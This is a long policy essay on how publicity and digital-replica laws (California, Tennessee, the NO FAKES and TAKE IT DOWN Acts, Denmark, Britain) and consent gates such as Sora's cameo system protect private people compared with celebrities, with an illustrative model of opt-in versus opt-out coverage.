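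Fame can also matter where the statute does not mention it. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car advertisement in which another singer imitated her. The court read "voice" in section 3344 to mean a person's actual voice, so Midler had to rely on judge-made law. The court limited its ruling to deliberate imitation of a widely known professional singer's distinctive voice. If an advertiser cloned a teacher's voice, the teacher would have a weaker claim than Midler by that standard.

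New York's law has been more useful to people who are not famous. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two working voice actors, sued the company Lovo for selling AI copies of their voices under other names. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their trademark and copyright claims but allowed the claims under New York's 1903 law, as amended, to go ahead.

The bigger obstacle for the teacher is that these laws require commercial use. A pupil who posts a fake that shows her shoplifting is not selling anything, so section 3344 and New York's statute do not apply, whether or not she is well known. She might sue for defamation or intentional infliction of emotional distress, but those claims have demanding tests of their own. The right of publicity was designed to stop misuse by advertisers, which affects actors far more often than teachers.

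### Fraley v. Facebook

The best-known victory for ordinary people began in 2011, when Facebook introduced advertisements called Sponsored Stories. If a user "liked" a company's page, Facebook could show the user's friends an advertisement with their name and profile picture. Users could not opt out. Angel Fraley and several other users sued under section 3344.

Facebook argued that non-celebrities had to show that their endorsement already had some commercial value. Judge Lucy Koh refused to dismiss the claim because the users had alleged that their endorsements were valuable to their friends, and could point to statements by Facebook's executives that a friend's recommendation sells better than an ordinary advertisement. Facebook also argued that it was reporting news, since users are in a sense public figures to their friends. Koh held that this would not excuse a commercial use.

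In another case in the same court that year, users sued Facebook for using their names and pictures to promote its "Friend Finder", and lost because they had not shown any injury. An unknown person can therefore win in California, but still has to explain how the use harmed them or made money for someone else. That was easier in *Fraley* because Facebook had put users' faces in paid advertisements.

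In 2013, a judge approved a $20 million settlement with Facebook. Of roughly 150 million people in the class, about 615,000, or 0.4 per cent, claimed their share, and each got $15. Most people eligible for payment did nothing, much like those who never fill in an opt-out form. Facebook also agreed to let users see and limit their appearances in Sponsored Stories, so the lawsuit produced a better opt-out instead of an opt-in rule. The lawyers secured these controls for all users, including those who had never heard of the lawsuit.

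### Damages and the cost of suing

A successful claimant under section 3344 gets $750 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use. The $750 minimum exists mainly for non-celebrities who would struggle to prove a financial loss. They can also claim for distress, but a jury may award little for it.

California's $750 minimum award does not grow with the number of copies. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company put an autograph expert's name on 14,060 certificates without permission. He sought $750 for each certificate, more than $10 million in all, but a California appeals court allowed him only $750 in total. Bette Midler won $400,000 over a single advertising campaign because the jury could base damages on what a singer of her standing would have charged.

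The National Center for State Courts estimated in 2013 that taking a typical civil case through trial cost between about $43,000, for a car accident, and $122,000, for professional malpractice. Most cases settle at lower cost, but a defendant who knows that the claimant cannot afford a trial has little reason to offer much. Section 3344 makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, which helps people with strong cases but discourages those with uncertain ones.

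Suppose each side would spend $50,000. A claimant who wins keeps the award, A, and recovers her costs. A claimant who loses pays L, which in California is both sides' costs, or $100,000. Suing is worthwhile on average only if her chance of winning is greater than

L / (A + L)

To break even on a lawsuit, a teacher seeking $750 would need a 99.3 per cent chance of winning, while an actor with a $400,000 loss would need only 20 per cent. These figures use hypothetical costs, and the odds would be worse for both if the defendant could not pay. But the gap comes from the size of the award and would remain at any realistic cost.

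A teacher could take a $750 claim to a California small claims court, where people generally appear without lawyers. That court can award money but cannot order someone to stop using her face. The other option is a class action such as *Fraley*, but that works only when one defendant has treated thousands of people alike, so it would not help her against a pupil with a grudge.

### Registers for the dead

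California and New York keep registers that resemble AI companies' opt-out lists, but these are for people claiming a dead person's publicity rights. In both states, an heir or other successor registers with the secretary of state and cannot recover damages for any use before registration, so an heir who has not heard of the register can lose money. California publishes its register online, where advertisers can look up who controls a dead actor's image.

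These registers exclude most private people because both statutes protect a dead person's likeness in advertising only if it had commercial value at death or gained it because of the death. Protection lasts 70 years in California and 40 in New York. The teacher's family would therefore normally have nothing to register, even though she could have sued over the same advertisement while alive.

Since 2025 California has also required consent for digital replicas of dead personalities in films, recordings and similar works. The minimum award for a violation is $10,000, more than 13 times the minimum for a living person whose face is used in an advertisement without consent. The two rules cover different uses, but lawmakers wrote the newer one mainly in response to performers and their estates.

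### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's 2024 Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, is broader. It gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, whether or not these have commercial value. "Voice" includes a simulation, which avoids the difficulty that Midler faced. Someone who makes an imitation available to the public, knowing that the person imitated did not authorise it, can be liable even if they were not advertising anything. Someone who distributes software whose primary purpose is to make unauthorised imitations of a particular person can also be liable.

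So the teacher would have a claim in Tennessee that she lacks in California, subject to exceptions for news, satire and other protected speech. But damages under the Act are limited to her actual losses and the defendant's profits, with no general minimum. If a pupil earned nothing from the fake and the teacher lost no income, she would have to prove other harm and might recover very little. An injunction ordering him to take the fake down would probably help her more than damages.

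Tennessee's Act gives everyone the same right, but musicians can use it more easily because a record company can sue on behalf of an artist it has under exclusive contract. The artist then has a well-funded organisation with its own reason to bring the case.

### The NO FAKES Act

Congress has considered a national digital-replica law since 2023. In May 2026, senators and representatives introduced the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act (NO FAKES Act) for the fourth time, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). After the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill, Senator Marsha Blackburn listed students, artists and songwriters among the people it would help, according to her office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026).

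The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give "each individual" the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A replica must be newly made by computer, highly realistic and readily identifiable as that person, so an obvious cartoon would not count. The person's likeness need not have commercial value, and the replica need not be used in advertising, so a teacher could object to the shoplifting fake on the same legal basis as an actor.

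However, the bill would impose liability for making a replica available to the public, not for creating one. It would also cover products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals". That would include a model trained to imitate one actress but not a general image generator, whose providers the bill expressly protects. An app that undresses whoever appears in an uploaded photograph might also fall outside the rule, since its makers have no specific person in mind. The rule on products therefore most helps people popular enough for someone to train a model to imitate them, while the teacher would have to pursue the pupil who posted the picture.

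#### Licences

A living adult could license their replica for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses, but could not sell the right. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), proposed by Coons and Blackburn, added that creditors could not take the right through bankruptcy. A licence for someone under 18 would need a court's approval, last at most five years and end when they turned 18.

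These conditions would make it harder to collect consent in bulk. A sentence allowing "any AI use" on a school's photograph form would probably not be specific enough. But the conditions do not apply where a union agreement covers digital replicas. A background actor who needs the job could still feel obliged to sign. A company could also keep using a replica after the licence expired, if the use was consistent with the licence's terms.

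#### Notices, fingerprints and counter-notices

The cheapest remedy in the bill is notice and takedown. The teacher, or someone acting for her, would send the platform a signed notice with her contact details, the location of the fake, and a statement that she believed in good faith that it was unauthorised and that no exception applied. The bill sets no deadline in hours or days, but to keep its protection from liability, the platform would have to remove the fake as soon as "technologically and practically feasible".

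Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to compute a digital fingerprint of the file, such as a hash, and remove matching files uploaded after they had processed the notice. Copies already on the site would have to be identified in a separate notice, and the fingerprint would not match a new fake of the same teacher. Platforms would have no general duty to search for fakes.

To contest the removal, the pupil would have to send a counter-notice under penalty of perjury, give his contact details, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court and sign in front of a notary. The platform could then restore the picture after at least 14 days unless the teacher sued. She could therefore start the process without a lawyer but might need one about two weeks later. Few pupils would go to a notary to defend a fake, but a determined adult harasser might, especially if he knew his target could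 not afford to sue.

The teacher would also take a risk by filing a careless notice. A knowing misrepresentation would cost at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as one. This should deter politicians from reporting satire as deception. It may also frighten people who have no one to tell them whether a cruel joke is legally a parody, whereas an agency would have staff who file such notices every week.

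If the teacher did not know who had posted the fake, she could ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the person. She would not have to file a lawsuit first.

#### Penalties

The minimum awards would be much larger than California's.

| Defendant | Minimum award |
|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work |
| Platform that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work |
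| Platform that did not | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work |
| Other company or organisation | $25,000 per work |

A successful claimant would also recover her legal fees, but a losing one would pay the other side's only if she had sued in bad faith. With the same invented costs as before, the teacher would need a 91 per cent chance of winning $5,000 to make suing worthwhile, instead of a 99.3 per cent chance of winning $750. The actor with a $400,000 loss would need an 11 per cent chance. The bill would make suing more worthwhile for both, but most private people would still have reason to stop at a takedown notice unless a lawyer took the case for a share of the winnings.

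#### Faces that match by coincidence

A late amendment limits liability when a deepfake happens to resemble someone who is not famous, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Under the amendment's text, the limit applies if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the person either has no public recognition or has a likeness without commercial value.

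That "or" makes the test wider than the word "famous" implies. A local councillor might be publicly recognised but have a face that nobody would pay to use. If a generator invented a face that happened to look like hers, she could not recover damages, though a film star might.

The amendment is sensible because an invented face may resemble one of millions of strangers, and an artist has no practical way to check them all. It should not affect the teacher's usual problem, since a pupil who uploads her portrait cannot plausibly call the likeness a coincidence. But a pupil who hid the upload could still claim coincidence, and the teacher might need the generator's records to refute him. A disclaimer that any resemblance was accidental would not help him, because the bill bars its use as evidence for this defence.

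#### Rights after death

Under the bill, anyone's heirs would control replicas of that person for ten years after the death without registering. They could then renew for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by filing a notice with the Copyright Office and showing recent, authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. A film or recording still on sale would be enough, so an actor's heirs could renew for decades with little effort, but the teacher's heirs would almost certainly lose control after ten years.

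If a person died at least ten years before the law's enactment, their heirs could register until 90 days after it took effect, but only if they could show that the person's likeness was used in the two years before enactment. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate, which had to ask OpenAI to block depictions of him in Sora, could probably qualify. Few families without a lawyer would learn of the deadline in time.

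### The bill in the Senate and the dispute over free speech

The Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act by voice vote on 18 June 2026 and sent it to the full Senate six days later. By then, the White House was discussing a deal to block state AI laws in return for national measures including the act and age verification, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*.

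On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He argued that the bill might cover satire from The Onion or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relies on Politico's account. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee. Coons replied that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

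Civil-liberties groups and industry both oppose the bill. Trendacosta (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Tell Congress*, argues that it would add a layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of replicas. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Roll Call that it would give platforms "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful material.

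The bill would give platforms an incentive to remove even lawful parodies, because they lose almost nothing by doing so but risk at least $25,000 if they leave up an unlawful replica after a notice. Section 230, the law that usually shields platforms from liability for users' posts, would not protect them because the bill classes the new right as intellectual property, which Section 230 does not cover.

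The sponsors reply that the bill already excludes news, documentary, commentary, satire and parody, except where the replica is sexually explicit. It also penalizes false notices and provides a way to contest removals. Blackburn argued on the Senate floor that it targets scams that would clearly be illegal offline. YouTube and TikTok, which would have to run the takedown system, support the bill, so not every large platform considers it unworkable. Large platforms may also find compliance easier than smaller competitors would.

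The text only partly supports that reply. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believed a picture was not a digital replica would owe only actual damages, but this limit does not cover a platform that recognised a realistic replica and wrongly judged it to be satire. Satire is the hardest case to judge, so cautious platforms would have reason to remove it on request. To file a counter-notice, the satirist would have to find a notary and disclose an address to a possibly powerful opponent. A little-known comedian may find this at least as hard as the teacher would find answering a counter-notice.

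American courts have already taken such concerns seriously. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, had sued to challenge it. That law regulated political speech directly, so judges might treat a fake of a teacher who is a private citizen differently. Still, the case suggests that a law protecting her would be easier to defend if it focused on private people and serious harms than if it also let senators object to realistic satire.

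### Intimate images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, sites and apps that mainly host users' material have had to provide a process for removing such images.

The victim sends a written, signed request that identifies the image and briefly explains why she believes it is non-consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. She does not have to be famous, show that her face has commercial value or hire a lawyer. If a platform ignores valid requests, the Federal Trade Commission can act against it, so she does not have to pay for enforcement. She cannot sue the platform under the Act, so she depends on the agency's priorities.

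Teenagers campaigned for the law, including Elliston Berry, a Texan who was 14 when a classmate made fake nude pictures of her and her friends. Her family spent months trying to get the pictures off Snapchat, and succeeded after Senator Cruz's office intervened. The Act was meant to get such pictures removed in two days without a senator's help.

The Act covers only intimate images, which the definition it borrows limits to pictures showing nudity or sexual conduct. This excludes the fake of the teacher shoplifting and many pictures like those that Grok made of women in bikinis. The removal process also does not cover a fake that a pupil keeps on his phone or sends by email.

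The Act's early use is hard to measure because it does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how quickly they respond or how many they refuse. To tell whether private persons benefit, researchers would need the number and success rate of requests that victims filed themselves, separate from those filed by agencies or monitoring firms. Without those figures, the only evidence that the Act serves ordinary people is its design.

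The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other critics objected to this law too. It has no counter-notice process and no penalty for false requests, so someone could abuse it to remove lawful pictures. In that respect it protects speakers less than the NO FAKES Act would. The law's narrow scope limits the harm, since few works of satire or journalism depend on a realistic nude fake.

### Denmark and Britain

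In July 2025, Denmark's government proposed a draft amendment to its copyright law that would prohibit making realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice available to the public without consent. The protection would last for the person's lifetime and 50 years afterwards, and would not depend on fame or commercial value. A separate provision covers imitations of artists' performances. Parody, satire and social criticism would generally remain lawful.

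The Danish draft treats the dead more equally than the American bill does, because a teacher's family would get the same 50 years of protection as an actor's, without having to renew it. Like the American bill, it covers only published imitations, so it would not apply to a fake that stays private. The draft contained no new fines for people who post imitations. Victims would have to request removal themselves and could seek compensation under ordinary Danish law. The draft set 31 March 2026 as its starting date.

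Britain gives people no general right over their likeness. Well-known people can use passing off, a claim against traders who misrepresent their goods as connected with someone else. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case after a radio station altered a photograph so that he appeared to be listening to it, and the singer Rihanna won one against Topshop over a T-shirt with her picture. Both had to show a reputation that customers would rely on. A teacher has no such reputation, so passing off comes closest of these laws to protecting only the famous.

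In a December 2024 consultation on copyright and AI, the British government asked whether the law on digital replicas was adequate. Performers and their unions have pressed for stronger rights. A new personality right would be difficult for the government because it would affect advertising, journalism and satire as well as AI, and would need exceptions that American states have spent decades arguing over. Copying a statute that requires commercial value would add little to the protection Irvine and Rihanna already had.

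Criminal law goes further for intimate fakes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence in England and Wales to create one of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence does not depend on publication, so a pupil who made a nude fake of his teacher could commit it without showing anyone the picture, although she and the police would still have to find out about it.

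### Consent on paper and the work of complaining

The table sets out what the main civil and takedown rules require of a living person.

| Law | Does the likeness need commercial value? | What it covers | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 3344 | No | Products and advertising | Find the use and sue |
| Pennsylvania's statute | Yes | Commercial and advertising uses | Find the use and sue |
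| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | No | Unauthorised imitations made public, and some tools | Find the use and sue |
| NO FAKES Act (a bill) | Only if the resemblance is coincidental | Realistic replicas made public, and some tools | Send a notice, and sue if the poster contests it |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | Intimate images on platforms | Send a request |
| British passing off | In effect, yes | False endorsement | Find the use and sue |

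Most of these laws have an opt-in default, since silence does not count as permission. But the person depicted still has to act, much as she would under an opt-out rule, and only after the harm has begun. In terms of the coverage formula, she does not need to enrol in advance, but she has to learn that the fake exists, recognise that it is unlawful and find the right form or court. An actor can pay a monitoring firm to find fakes and a lawyer to handle the rest.

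The legal right can still prevent some depictions even if the person depicted would never complain. An advertising agency that fears a lawsuit will ask for a signature before it uses anyone's face, and this caution protects a teacher who doesn't know the law. Such deterrence depends on potential defendants having money, a reputation and a fixed address. It does little to stop an anonymous user, or a 15-year-old who has never heard of the right of publicity and doesn't expect his teacher to see the picture.

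## Opt-in rules and mixed defaults

Publicity law often requires consent, but the person depicted has to enforce it after the harm has begun. A consent gate works earlier by blocking a product from depicting a real person until that person has given verified permission. OpenAI ran the best-known one in its video app, Sora, from September 2025 until the app closed in April 2026.

### Recording a cameo

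Sora users who wanted to appear in videos first recorded a "cameo", which OpenAI later renamed a "character". OpenAI described this as a short, one-time video and audio recording that verified the user's identity and captured their likeness. A reviewer in Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network* recalls reciting a series of numbers and moving their head as the app instructed. A pupil with only a photograph of his teacher could not easily do that in her place. OpenAI did not mention a passport or other document, so the check seems to have linked a live face to an account without establishing the user's legal name.

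Users then chose whether only they, their friends or everyone on the app could use their cameo in videos, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The app notified them when someone else used their cameo, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). They could see and delete any video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts.

OpenAI soon added finer controls. From October 2025, users could tell Sora not to put them in political commentary or make them say a particular word, according to 9to5Mac. A later "strict mode" limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to a person's appearance.

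A user withdrew consent by revoking other people's access to the cameo. This stopped new videos, and the user could delete old ones from the app, but not copies of published videos that people had already downloaded. When OpenAI closed Sora, it promised to permanently delete all user data after a final export period.

People who opened their cameos to strangers had to keep checking the videos that others made. The journalist Katie Notopoulos checked hers and found a video in which she appeared pregnant, made by someone whose profile contained only similar fetish videos. In *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, Willison doubts that any filter could recognise every fetish. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul also let others use his cameo. Scientific American explains this as a reasonable choice for someone who makes money from attention, but a teacher would have little to gain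 from it.

### Gaps in Sora's gate

According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI at launch blocked text requests for public figures and blocked videos of any real person who had not recorded a cameo. It also restricted uploads of pictures showing a realistic person, a rule that would have covered the teacher's staff portrait.

OpenAI's opt-in rule did not cover dead people, so Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate had to complain. An OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop that the rule protected "a living person's likeness".

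Sora's identity check could also accept consent from an impostor. *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, got past the check within 24 hours. Its researchers used public footage of chief executives and entertainers, and successfully imitated every person they tried. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a "sophisticated deepfake system", while Reality Defender's chief executive said that any smart 10th grader could find the tools. Reality Defender benefits from publicity about deepfakes, but OpenAI did not dispute that the method had worked. This weakness probably exposed famous people more than teachers, because an impostor could find hours of footage of anyone famous.

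The largest gap in the teacher's protection appeared later. By March 2026, Sora users could upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had agreed, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI filtered these videos more strictly than cameos, and filtered those made from pictures of children more strictly still. But a pupil could falsely attest that his teacher had agreed. The block on public figures remained, so an actor now had stronger protection than a teacher.

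OpenAI tested some of Sora's filters with prompts designed to defeat them. The filters caught 98.4 per cent of forbidden sexual videos that used someone's likeness and allowed 97.6 per cent of the harmless videos in the same category. OpenAI did not publish how often Sora recognised a real person who had not recorded a cameo, which would show whether the opt-in rule worked.

### The case for depiction without consent

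If every generator required consent, the people with the most to hide could veto pictures that criticised them and allow only flattering ones. A comedian may want to show a senator dodging a question, a historian may want to animate a dictator's speech that survives only as a transcript, and a news programme may want to reconstruct a meeting at which ministers took bribes. The people depicted, or their heirs, would refuse. Sora's option to refuse political commentary is harmless when a teacher uses it, but a senator who could open a cameo to supporters and exclude critics would distort public debate.

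Two cases in the Delhi High Court show the difference between exploiting someone's identity and criticising a politician. In early 2026 the court stopped the release of an AI-generated film that used the name and likeness of the Telugu actor Akira Nandan without his consent, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Delhi High Court Grants Interim Injunction Against AI-Generated Movie* (2026). The court made the order before hearing from the film's makers.

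The member of parliament Raghav Chadha was less successful. He asked the court to protect his personality rights, India's counterpart to the right of publicity, against social media posts, but he dropped that claim at the hearing and relied on defamation, SCC Online reports. The court ordered the removal of only some of the posts, according to ThePrint's *Delhi HC orders takedown of certain ‘defamatory’ content against Raghav Chadha* (2026). LiveLaw reports that the court found most of the posts satirical and said that public figures must accept satire as an inevitable part of their profession. Under a consent gate, a generator would have refused to make such pictures, so the court would have had none to examine.

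Supporters of opt-in can answer that an opt-out list also lets a senator veto satire once an aide fills in the form. Private people such as teachers have no aides to do this for them, so an opt-out rule without exceptions could block much of the same satire as an opt-in rule while leaving most private people unprotected. This seems to me the best reply, but it shows only that both defaults need an exception for commentary.

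Another reply is that satirists do not need realistic fakes. They can draw a cartoon, hire an impressionist or edit real footage, and a consent rule limited to realistic depictions would still allow all three. However, a television show can afford an impressionist or a film crew more easily than a student with a phone can, so the rule would burden unknown satirists most.

Lawmakers can also write exceptions for satire and news, as the NO FAKES Act does, but people have to be able to rely on them. FIRE, a free-speech group, points out that the bill exempts news only if the replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called the exceptions in the 2025 version "cold comfort for those who cannot afford to litigate". EFF wrote of another early draft that most creators and activists, unlike the powerful, don't have lawyers on retainer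 to defend their speech. The counter-notice added in 2026 partly addresses this complaint.

### Consent in the small print

An opt-in rule can fail to protect private people when a company obtains permission that they did not knowingly or freely give. This can happen through bundled consent, which is permission that someone gives as part of an agreement they are signing for another reason, such as opening an account or starting a job. If a social network's terms of service let other users depict its members, every member would count as having opted in. A member who objected would have to discover the clause and withdraw, just as she would under an opt-out rule. She might be worse off than under an opt-out rule, since the company could point to her agreement.

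According to SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, film and television producers used to hide consent to digital replicas in their standard terms and conditions. Some also demanded scans when an actor was already on set and in a poor position to refuse.

The union's contracts now separate the permission from the job paperwork. A producer must give at least 48 hours' notice of a scan, or notice at hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas*. The request must be clear and conspicuous, and the performer must sign or initial it separately. Putting the request in bold type does not replace the signature or initials, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024).

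Agreeing to a scan does not give the producer permission to use the replica. With a few exceptions, the producer must provide a "reasonably specific description" of each use and get separate consent for it. A producer may ask about several episodes at once, but must identify each one and describe what the replica will do in it. The SAG-AFTRA (2026) form for commercials likewise has separate sections for creating a replica, using an existing one, and giving the details of each use.

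Producers found ambiguities to argue over in the first version of these rules, which SAG-AFTRA won in 2023. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, it defined a replica as one made with the performer's "physical participation". It was therefore unclear whether the rules applied to a replica that a studio built from ordinary footage. Producers also needed no new consent for changes that kept a performance substantially as scripted, but it was unclear which script counted.

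The 2026 agreement closes both gaps, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Replicas made without a scan get the same protection, and a script counts only if the performer received it by the day of the scene. For productions that start filming in July 2027 or later, studios will need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. They may not use replicas to replace striking performers where the use requires consent. A studio that sells a replica generally remains responsible for how the buyer treats it. Members approved the agreement with over 91 per cent of the vote, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

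Even under these terms, consent is not fully free. SAG-AFTRA tells members that a producer can refuse to hire someone who will not be scanned. Under the 2026 agreement, the producer must have a business reason for the scan but does not automatically have to disclose it. A studio that licenses performances to an outside company to train a commercial AI system must notify the union and, on request, discuss the deal. The summary includes no right for individual performers to refuse.

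Critics also doubt the phrase "reasonably specific." In Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Regulations*, a commentator, Aaron-Stelluto, worried that it might let studios change a replica's purpose later. SAG-AFTRA replies that arbitrators would read the phrase strictly. The union can at least take such a dispute to arbitration for a member, while social network users don't have that help.

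A similar rule for schools could require a separate signature for AI depiction and a description of each use. It would also have to stop schools from penalising teachers who refused, a protection that SAG-AFTRA has not won for actors at the hiring stage.

### Four mixed rules

Consent matters more for some depictions than for others. Public Knowledge's *Digital Replicas, Part III* separates commercial harms, such as lost work for performers, from harms to dignity and to democracy. A mixed rule can set different defaults for different people or uses, or it can keep an opt-out default and make opting out easier. Each version requires someone to make a judgement, and who is harmed by a mistake depends on the version.

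| Rule | Who has to classify | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in for private persons, with an exception for commentary on public figures | The generator's operator judges the person and the purpose | Private persons mistaken for public figures, and satirists whose commentary the operator does not recognise |
| Opt-in only for sexual, commercial or deceptive uses | The operator judges the content; platforms and courts judge later uses | People whose fakes look harmless when made, and users whose harmless pictures a filter refuses |
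| Enrolment through unions or agencies | The organisation decides whom to enrol and what to refuse | People without an organisation, and members who wanted to be depicted |
| One request that binds all providers | The registry checks identity, and each provider matches faces or names | People who have not enrolled, and users whom a false match blocks everywhere |

An exception for public figures would require staff to decide who is important enough, which Joanne Jang wanted OpenAI to avoid. A legislature could reduce this problem by publishing a list of offices whose holders are open to commentary and treating everyone else as private. This would protect the teacher, because the pupil could not get around the rule by calling his fake of the teacher shoplifting a parody. But it might also prevent a satirist from depicting a corrupt local developer who held no office.

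An operator could use a rough substitute for such a list by allowing commentary in text requests, which work mainly for public figures, and requiring permission for uploads. This would fail if the generator began to fetch photographs from the web, and it would hinder satire of a mayor whom the model could not depict without an upload.

Rules based on use work best for sexual images, which a filter can block without identifying anyone. Commercial use is much harder to detect. A picture of an actor holding a can of drink might be a joke between friends or an advertisement, and the generator cannot distinguish the two. OpenAI acknowledged in Sora's system card that some deceptive content depends heavily on context, which classifiers cannot easily detect. The shoplifting fake might look like a scene from a crime drama until the pupil posts it with the teacher's name. Notopoulos's video would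 also have passed a simple test for nudity.

Individuals avoid most of the work if an organisation enrols them. A teachers' union could register its members using their staff portraits, much as states transferred whole do-not-call lists to the federal one. The union would need members' permission to share data about their faces, and would have to let them choose differently. Some performers welcome imitation. In 2023 the musician Grimes offered to split royalties equally with anyone who made a successful song with her AI voice.

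A single binding request would work like California's deletion platform for data brokers. It would raise compliance among companies the law covers, but the teacher would still have to know about it and enrol. A fraudulent or mistaken entry would take effect everywhere, so the registry would need a quick way to correct it.

### A worked example

The coverage formula can show how much these differences might matter. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a depiction registry.

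| Step under an opt-out rule | Represented performer | Private person |
|---|---|---|
| Knows of the scheme (a) | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Is eligible and able to apply (e) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Enrols (r) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| System recognises them (m) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Operator honours the refusal (h) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Multiplying each column gives the coverage:

Performer: 0.95 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.62

Private person: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.03

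The scheme would prevent about 62 per cent of unwanted depictions of the performer and 3 per cent of those of the private person, a ratio of about 23 to 1. The first three inputs for the private person imply that 6 per cent of private people enrol, close to the 5.4 per cent of English patients who have opted out of sharing their health records. The inputs for the performer are less well supported, because no registry has published the share of performers it has enrolled.

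Now suppose private people enrolled as readily as Americans said they had joined the do-not-call registry, so that a × e × r = 0.76. Their coverage would rise to

0.76 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.34

In this example the performer's enrolment is also 0.76, so the remaining gap comes entirely from matching. More publicity or an easier form would do little to close it. The registry would need a better way to recognise an unknown face in an upload.

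Under an opt-in rule, nobody has to enrol to be protected. If the system has a 0.8 chance of recognising that a request shows a real person, and the operator then refuses 90 per cent of the time, coverage is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

for the performer and the private person alike. The private person gains far more from the change, because the performer already had 62 per cent.

### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were. Its figures are percentages of unwanted depictions prevented.

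| Assumption | Performer, opt-out | Private person, opt-out | Performer, opt-in | Private person, opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 62 | 3 | 72 | 72 |
| A union enrols 60% of private persons | 62 | 27 | 72 | 72 |
| Private enrolment reaches the do-not-call level | 62 | 34 | 72 | 72 |
| Opt-in system recognises real people half the time | 62 | 3 | 45 | 45 |
| Half of all attempts use tools that ignore every refusal | 31 | 1 | 36 | 36 |
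| False claims of consent get past the gate in 80% of attempts against private persons | 62 | 3 | 72 | 14 |

Changing a single input is unlikely to remove performers' advantage over private people under opt-out. Even if every private person who knew of the scheme and could apply did enrol, their coverage would reach only 9 per cent, and perfecting any other single step would achieve less. For the two groups to have equal coverage, enrolment among performers who could enrol would have to fall below 4 per cent. The ratio of performers' coverage to private people's is much less certain. It would fall from 23 to about 6 if only a fifth of those performers enrolled.

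With equal compliance, opt-in protects the performer better than opt-out only if the system recognises real people more than 68 per cent of the time. This threshold is the performer's enrolment rate multiplied by their chance of a match. For the private person it is 3 per cent, but it would be 38 per cent if private people enrolled at do-not-call rates. A very popular opt-out registry could therefore protect even private people better than a poor consent gate.

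Whether opt-in protects people equally depends on who has to prove consent. In the last row, uploaders only have to claim that a private person consented, while famous faces are blocked separately, as on Sora by March 2026. The private person's coverage falls to 14 per cent. If more than about 96 per cent of false claims succeeded, opt-in would protect the private person less than the original opt-out scheme. That could happen when the only check is a box to tick, since people who intend harm are the most likely to lie. A gate that requires a live recording from the person depicted would be much harder to pass, though Reality Defender's test shows that it could still be passed.

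Compliance affects both defaults equally if the performer and the private person face the same mix of tools, but they may not. If the teacher's harassers mostly use downloaded models, her coverage will be low under either default, and changing the default will not bring it close to 72 per cent.

Coverage also doesn't count the harmless uploads that a system refuses. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 uploads that show real people lead to unwanted depictions. With the original inputs, an opt-in system would stop about 7 of those, but it would also refuse about 713 of the 990 harmless uploads if no one had obtained verified permission. If nine in ten of the harmless uploads had permission that the system accepted, it would refuse about 71. How these refusals weigh against the teacher's protection depends heavily on how easily a willing friend can give permission.
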